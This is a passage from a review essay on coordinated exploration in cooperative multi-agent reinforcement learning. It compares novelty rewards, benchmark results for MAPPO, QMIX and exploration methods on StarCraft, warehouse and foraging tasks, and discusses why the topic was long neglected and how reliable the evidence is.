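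In the package task, they also checked whether the constraint blocks useful detours by looking at steps where the immediate outcome was worse than expected but the longer-term estimate was favourable. After 6 million steps, the policy was learning from novelty in 80% of these cases with adjustable budgets, compared with 21% with fixed budgets. The returns were 0.76 with adjustable budgets and 0.16 with fixed ones.

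### Individual or joint novelty

EFXplorer's constraint covers the whole team, but each agent's novelty reward depends only on its own state. Son and colleagues compared this reward with two alternatives within the same method, one based on distances between joint states and the other on distances between the agents' observations, which include teammates. Individual novelty did best with both centralised training and independent learners, and did best again in further tests on three VMAS tasks.

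They attribute the poor results of joint novelty to the difficulty of estimating it. A distance involves two states, so the problem grows even faster with team size than it does for visit counts. On a grid of 100 cells, one agent has 10,000 pairs of positions, while a team of four has 10¹⁶ pairs of joint positions. Observations are easier to handle, but what an agent sees changes as its teammates learn, which disturbs the estimates.

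This is strong evidence for these tasks, because the comparison kept the learner, the constraint and the kind of distance the same. But it conflicts with results from tasks that need close coordination, where JIM (Toquebiau and colleagues) and the CCL reward (Aydeniz and colleagues) did better than rewards based only on each agent's own observations. In 2021, Hao and colleagues had already listed two related open questions: how to estimate intrinsic rewards in large teams, and how to reconcile individual rewards with team-wide ones.

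The tasks differ most in what agents can learn from the task reward. In the VMAS and MPE tasks, agents usually receive reward at every step, as a load or an agent gets closer to its goal. Four agents must push the heavy package together, but any movement in the right direction is rewarded immediately. Individual novelty only has to bring the agents to the package, and they can learn the rest from the task reward. Aydeniz and colleagues' rovers receive no reward until a required number of them, called the coupling factor, meet at a site. In Toquebiau and colleagues' tasks, the reward can even lead agents away from the best combination.

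Toquebiau and colleagues also measure novelty differently, scoring one joint observation at a time without having to learn distances between pairs, so the failure of joint successor distance in EFXplorer doesn't show that every joint measure would fail. They point out that the joint observation grows only in proportion to the number of agents, and they expect their networks to compress it. But the number of possible situations still grows exponentially, and their robot tasks had only two agents, so it's unclear whether a joint measure would work with eight.

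Estimation can't be the only obstacle either. In Iqbal and Sha's treasure tasks, even exact joint counts slowed learning, because most new combinations didn't help.

An experiment could separate the two explanations in an environment small enough for exact counts. Three agents on a 5-by-5 grid have 15,625 joint positions, which fit easily in a table. The agents would have to reach a site with a coupling factor of one, two or three, and would be rewarded either for every step closer or only for success. The same learner would train separately with each of four novelty rewards, which would measure individual or joint novelty using either exact counts or a learned estimate. The weight of each reward would need separate tuning, because a weight that suits one could be far too large for another.

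Suppose all three agents must meet, and they are rewarded only when they do. If exact joint counts work better than individual counts but the learned joint estimate doesn't, estimation is the obstacle and a better estimator should help. If exact joint counts also do worse than individual counts, the team is spending its time on useless combinations, and no estimator will fix that. Repeating the experiment with larger teams would show how soon the learned estimate breaks down.

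## Why so little was done, and how much has been done since

Researchers rarely publish their reasons for leaving a problem alone, so any explanation for the gap that Iqbal and Sha saw in 2019 rests on indirect evidence. One explanation is that teams of agents could pass the usual tests without coordinating their exploration. It is the easiest to check because several research groups have run standard algorithms on those tests.

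### Tests that random actions can pass

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, took proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for single agents, and applied it to teams with few changes. In their version, MAPPO, a policy network gives a probability for each action, and every agent draws its action from those probabilities. A critic, which sees information about the whole team during training, estimates the return to expect. For the actions the agents took, training increases the average of

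min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A ) + σH

Here A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the critic expected, and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.2, raising the probability of a good action from 10% to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further does not, so policies change slowly. H is the entropy of the action probabilities, and adding it with a small weight σ discourages agents from settling on one action too early. MAPPO has no other means of exploration. It keeps no record of visited states, and each agent draws its action separately.

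This was enough for SMAC, the collection of StarCraft battles that many papers use for comparison. MAPPO's median win rate over six runs was at least 84% on all 23 maps. Yu and colleagues tuned QMIX over an equally large set of options, and it won more than 75% of games on all but two maps. On the map where six units face 24 enemies, MAVEN's shared plans had given it a large lead over QMIX. With up to 10 million training steps, the tuned QMIX won 84% of games there and MAPPO won 100%. A shared plan may therefore speed up learning on that map, but it isn't necessary.

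The rewards in SMAC make exploration easy. Schäfer (2024) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Exploration in Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that agents receive a reward for damaging an enemy unit as well as for defeating it. They can therefore learn from a random shot that hits, even before they defeat an enemy.

Yu and colleagues found much the same in Google Research Football, where a small team tries to score against scripted opponents. With frequent rewards, MAPPO scored in 66% to 95% of attempts across six scenarios. CDS, which gives agents an intrinsic reward for behaving differently from each other, averaged lower in every scenario, though only slightly in one. In the two battles that Oh and colleagues used in SMAX, the simulator modelled on StarCraft, the best methods with novelty rewards scored only slightly higher than plain MAPPO, and others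 scored far lower. MAPPO reached 0.542 and 0.430, while the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the balance between novelty and the task during training, reached 0.200 and 0.258.

Exploring with random actions can also work when rewards are sparse. Schäfer compared nine algorithms without novelty rewards on 25 tasks. In level-based foraging, where a perfect return is 1, the best algorithm reached at least 0.89 in all seven tasks. In the multi-robot warehouse, robots are rewarded only for delivering requested shelves to a workstation, and they must put each shelf back before delivering another.

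| Warehouse task | MAPPO | PPO without a central critic | QMIX | Independent deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, two robots | 21.2 | 20.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Tiny, four robots | 49.4 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Small, four robots | 27.0 | 19.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Schäfer trained the PPO methods for 40 million steps here and the Q-learning methods for only 4 million, so that all of them made the same number of updates. The shorter training doesn't seem to fully explain QMIX's failure. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) trained every algorithm for 40 million steps on harder versions of the warehouse, and QMIX still scored no more than 0.01. Random actions evidently lead to occasional deliveries, and MAPPO learns much more from those deliveries than QMIX does.

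### Tests that random actions fail

Most of these algorithms still fail at the penalty and climbing games that Claus and Boutilier described in 1998. Schäfer had agents play 25 rounds per episode, so the best possible return is 250 in the penalty game and 275 in the climbing game. Without a penalty, all nine algorithms scored within a point of 250. With penalties from −25 to −100 and one network shared by both agents, all nine ended at about 50, which means they chose the safe outcome, worth 2, in every round. In the climbing game, MAPPO and three related algorithms scored 175 in every run, or 7 per round. The agents had at least 250,000 rounds to learn from and only nine joint actions, so they almost certainly tried the best one many times. They failed because a partner's random actions made it look bad. A reward for unfamiliar states wouldn't help, since the game has only one state.

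Other tasks do require the agents to discover something rare. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained 11 algorithms on a foraging task with three agents and two items on an 11-by-11 grid. Ten scored zero, and QMIX averaged 0.08 out of 1. If all three agents must load an item at once and each chooses at random among six actions, they will all choose to load in one step out of 216 on average, even when they are already standing in the right places. Grid size matters less than one might expect. On a 30-by-30 grid with seven agents and four items, MAA2C, a simple actor-critic method, reached 0.71.

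No algorithm found an effective policy in either of two further tasks. One was a maze in which two players must move to opposite sides to break through walls, and the other was a kitchen where two cooks share a ring-shaped corridor.

The effect of the reward is clearest where researchers have tested the same task with frequent and with sparse rewards.

| Task and method | Frequent rewards | Sparse rewards |
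|---|---|---|
| Three marines against three, QMIX | wins 97% | wins 0% |
| Three stalkers against five zealots, CMAE | wins 81% | wins 0% |
| Predators and prey, QMIX | return of 31.2 | return of 0.05 |
| Predators and prey, MADDPG | return of 12.5 | return of 2.04 |

Only the second row is a controlled comparison, taken from Liu and colleagues' experiments. The first combines a result from Yu and colleagues with one from Liu and colleagues. Schäfer also tested QMIX on a sparse version of the battle between marines, where a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a defeat −1, and it averaged 0.00. His own method, in which agents also learn from their teammates' experience, averaged −0.03 because the agents had learned to run away. In the last two rows the returns are on different scales, so only the ranking of the methods can be compared. A researcher who tested only the usual version, with frequent rewards,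 would have picked the wrong method for the sparse one, because QMIX had the highest return of all nine algorithms with frequent rewards but learned almost nothing with sparse ones, while MADDPG went from near the bottom to the top.

One might expect methods with built-in exploration rewards to do well on these harder tests. Papadopoulos and colleagues included four, each extending a standard algorithm. EMC and CDS both extend QPLEX, a relative of QMIX. EMC adds curiosity about each agent's value, and CDS adds its reward for diversity. MASER extends QMIX with subgoals taken from past experience, and EOI extends MAA2C with a reward for individuality. The table lists each standard algorithm just before its extensions.

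| Task | QPLEX | EMC | CDS | QMIX | MASER | MAA2C | EOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8×8, three agents | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Foraging, 12×12, two agents | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Warehouse, two robots | 0.61 | 1.66 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 6.58 |
| Warehouse, four robots | 11.73 | 0.00 | 27.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 | 12.09 |
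| Pressure plates, four agents | −652 | −4,518 | −1,926 | −211 | −88 | −282 | −3,051 |

The extensions lowered the score in every foraging task shown. CDS and EOI helped in the two warehouse tasks, and MASER had the best score of all 11 algorithms on the pressure-plate task, where doors stay open only while an agent stands on a plate. But with six agents, MASER's score fell to −5,257, and MAPPO had the best score, −494.

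Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that EMC and MASER guide exploration with value estimates, which are misleading when agents almost never receive a reward. They ran each method with the settings its inventors recommend for difficult tasks, in most cases StarCraft battles, and did little further tuning. This weakens the comparison, because Schäfer's experiments with single agents show that results with intrinsic rewards depend heavily on the size of the reward and how fast it fades. None of the four methods rewards agents for places that are new to the team, so the study doesn't test Iqbal and Sha's idea or CMAE.

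Easy benchmarks are therefore a good explanation for slow progress in the 2020s. A researcher whose agents already win nearly every StarCraft battle has little reason to work on exploration. But easy benchmarks can't explain the gap before 2019, because the StarCraft benchmark, SMAC, dates only from that year. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues released the foraging and warehouse environments a year later, in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020).

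### Borrowing from single agents

A second explanation is that centralised training encouraged researchers to think of a team as one large agent and to import existing single-agent methods. Hao and colleagues partly support this, observing that most multi-agent exploration methods extend single-agent techniques.

MAPPO shows how well importing a single-agent algorithm could work. On 22 of the 23 SMAC maps, PPO agents whose critics used only each agent's own observations came within four percentage points of MAPPO. Most of the success therefore came from the single-agent algorithm, and sharing information during training added little. Given results like these, a researcher could reasonably leave exploration unchanged.

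Yet treating the team as one agent can also lead to coordinated exploration. Brafman and Tennenholtz's team version of R-max treated the team this way, and its agents explored together as a result. Centralised training also made most of the later methods possible, because it lets agents pool their visit counts or pursue a common goal. In 2019, Christianos criticised researchers for using the shared information to improve value estimates but not to decide what to try. This criticism doesn't explain why they missed the opportunity.

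### More urgent problems

Perhaps other difficulties seemed more pressing. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the recent literature into four categories: emergent behaviour, communication, cooperation, and agents that model other agents. They listed "global exploration" among the difficulties of multi-agent learning, along with non-stationarity and credit assignment, but did not give it its own category.

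Later surveys have a similar emphasis. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning: A Comprehensive Survey* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) lists earlier surveys on specialised topics, including non-stationarity, communication, agent modelling, safety and knowledge transfer, but none on exploration. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making* (2025) also describes earlier surveys, including one on communication and one on the non-stationarity that opponents cause.

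Such lists are better evidence of what researchers pay attention to than of what research exists. Huh and Mohapatra's list omits a long survey of exploration that Hao and colleagues had posted in 2021, which has a part on multi-agent methods. Categories also hide work that fits more than one. A paper on agents that learn to open doors for each other could be listed under either cooperation or exploration.

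Researchers had good reason to work on the other problems, because solving them improved results. Yu and colleagues identified five choices that strongly affect MAPPO, all of which concern the stability or accuracy of learning. For example, PPO can make several passes over a batch of experience before collecting more. Tens of passes are common in single-agent work, but 15 left MAPPO with a poor policy on difficult StarCraft maps, while five or ten worked well. Yu and colleagues suspect that fewer passes help because the agents' policies change less between batches, which reduces non-stationarity. Teams that fail for this reason may look as if they had explored too little.

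The surveys make it fairly clear that researchers focused on other problems. They don't show that work on communication or credit assignment displaced work on exploration, since both literatures could have grown together, as they did after 2019.

### Nothing to count

Single-agent researchers had the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which anyone can count the rooms an agent has reached. Research on teams had no equivalent. In 2020, Papoudakis and colleagues complained that the field lacked commonly used evaluation tasks and criteria. Hao and colleagues compared single-agent exploration methods on a common set of tests, but did not do the same for teams because, they said, there were no common benchmarks.

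The large comparisons since then have ranked methods by task reward. Schäfer reported the highest and average returns during training, and Papadopoulos and colleagues reported the return of the best policy. Neither number measures exploration, because a team that has searched 95% of a building without finding the treasure scores the same as one that never left the entrance. A method may also score well because its learning algorithm is better, as MAPPO did in the warehouse.

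Redundant exploration is easy to measure in a simple search. The measure is the number of places that at least one agent has seen, divided by the sum of the numbers that each agent has seen. If two agents search the same two rooms, the result is 2/4, or 50%, and if they search different rooms it is 100%. But this measure would give a low score to a team that has to stay together, and it would miss a new combination of familiar positions. Zamboni and colleagues' three kinds of state entropy also differ in what counts as exploration. Researchers probably lack an agreed measure because they disagree about what a team should explore.

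It is hard to say how much this held the field back. The lack of a measure makes methods difficult to compare, but researchers still invented many after 2019.

### Late tools

A simpler explanation for the years before 2019 may be that the necessary tools were new. To coordinate a search of a large environment, agents need a way to tell which states are unfamiliar. Pseudo-counts made this practical for single agents in 2016, and random network distillation followed in 2018. MADDPG, one of the first widely used deep learning methods for teams, dates from 2017. Before these methods, researchers could study coordinated exploration only in environments small enough to list every state in a table, and several did. Iqbal and Sha wrote their paper about three years after the tools appeared, which isn't long for researchers to combine work from two fields.

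This explanation fits the sequence of events better than the others. Wang and colleagues, Christianos, and Mahajan and colleagues all published work on exploration in teams in 2019, the same year as Iqbal and Sha, as one would expect if the tools had just become available to everyone. But this is still an inference from dates, and it doesn't explain why researchers with small environments, where counting was easy, studied joint actions so much more than states.

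### Is the subject still neglected?

In 2019 Iqbal and Sha could name three earlier works, none of which addressed their problem. A survey by Hao and colleagues, which passed peer review in January 2023, still described exploration in deep multi-agent learning as "at an early stage". By June 2025, *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cited at least 11 works on teams with "exploration" in their titles, including Iqbal and Sha's, and two more whose titles refer to intrinsic rewards for teams. The true number is certainly higher, because a reference list includes only a selection of the existing work.

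Researchers have continued to publish new methods. *PIMAEX*, which uses incentives between peers, appeared in January 2025, and *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* followed in February. In 2026, Aydeniz and colleagues introduced a counterfactual reward in February, Oh and colleagues introduced a weighting scheme in May, and EFXplorer appeared in November. According to Oh and colleagues, adding a novelty reward for each agent to the task reward is now the "dominant framework" for exploration in cooperative teams.

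Researchers who say that coordinated exploration has been little studied have an interest in saying so, because a paper is easier to publish if it fills a gap. Most of those who described a gap went on to fill it. Wang and colleagues did so in 2019, as did Iqbal and Sha. Hao and colleagues called for a comprehensive survey of exploration and provided one in the same paper.

Researchers have the same incentive to find gaps in the literature as they did in 2019, but the gaps they report are much narrower. In 2019, Iqbal and Sha found little work on multi-agent exploration of any kind. Seven years later, Oh and colleagues wrote that researchers had studied which novelty signal to use far more than how strongly each agent should respond to it. That complaint makes sense only in a field that already has many novelty signals. The broad claim that the subject is under-studied was roughly right for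 large state spaces in 2019, but it is now out of date.

### How far to trust the results

Most of the evidence comes from small numbers of runs. Schäfer and Papadopoulos and colleagues used five random seeds for each method and task, Yu and colleagues mostly six to ten, and Oh and colleagues ten. Having few runs matters more for exploration than for many other topics because a team often either finds the reward or never learns anything. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each succeeds in half its runs. With five runs each, one will lead by at least 40 percentage points by chance in 34% of comparisons. With ten runs each, this happens in 12% of comparisons.

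Repeating experiments with more seeds takes a lot of computing time. Schäfer trained nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with and without shared networks, using five seeds each. These 2,250 runs took 138,916 hours of processor time, or almost 16 years, not counting the search for good settings. Twenty seeds would have taken about 63 years. Exploration methods can take even longer to train. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' warehouse tasks, training took 12 hours on average for MAPPO and 19 days for EMC, an exploration method.

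The environments are also narrow. They are mostly grids, particle worlds and simulated battles, and most experiments on exploration use between two and ten agents. Grids make it easy to count visits, which favours methods that depend on counting. Schäfer's work with the logistics company Dematic, in which agents fulfil orders in large simulated warehouses, is closer to a real application. His method first assigns each agent a part of the warehouse, then lets it choose a task there, and rules out actions that would achieve nothing. This makes each agent's search smaller without a novelty reward, and the method did better than both the industry's usual rules and standard multi-agent learning.

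Authors usually choose and tune the methods they compare with their own, and independent tests tend to be less favourable to the authors' method. MAVEN failed on Iqbal and Sha's treasure tasks, and the influence methods of Wang and colleagues needed hundreds of millions of steps when Liu and colleagues ran them. Oh and colleagues tested MAVEN again, along with COIN, a 2023 method with separate policies for exploration and the task. Both had lower average returns than plain MAPPO on all four tasks with discrete actions. In tag, MAPPO scored 3,622, MAVEN 2,329 and COIN 216. With simulated robots, both beat ordinary PPO on two of three tasks. When the robot had to carry a ball, PPO scored 830, MAVEN 1,498 and COIN 1,702.

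Most of these retests aren't neutral either, because they come from papers that promote a rival method. Oh and colleagues chose settings for every method from two or three candidates, using a single run per environment. A method that is sensitive to its settings can easily lose under those conditions. The comparison by Papadopoulos and colleagues is the most impartial, because they had no exploration method to promote, but they hardly tuned anything. A fair test would give each method the same tuning effort on the same sparse tasks, with enough runs to tell a real difference from luck. It would also include the simplest form of coordination, a visit count shared by the whole team, which none of the large comparisons tested.
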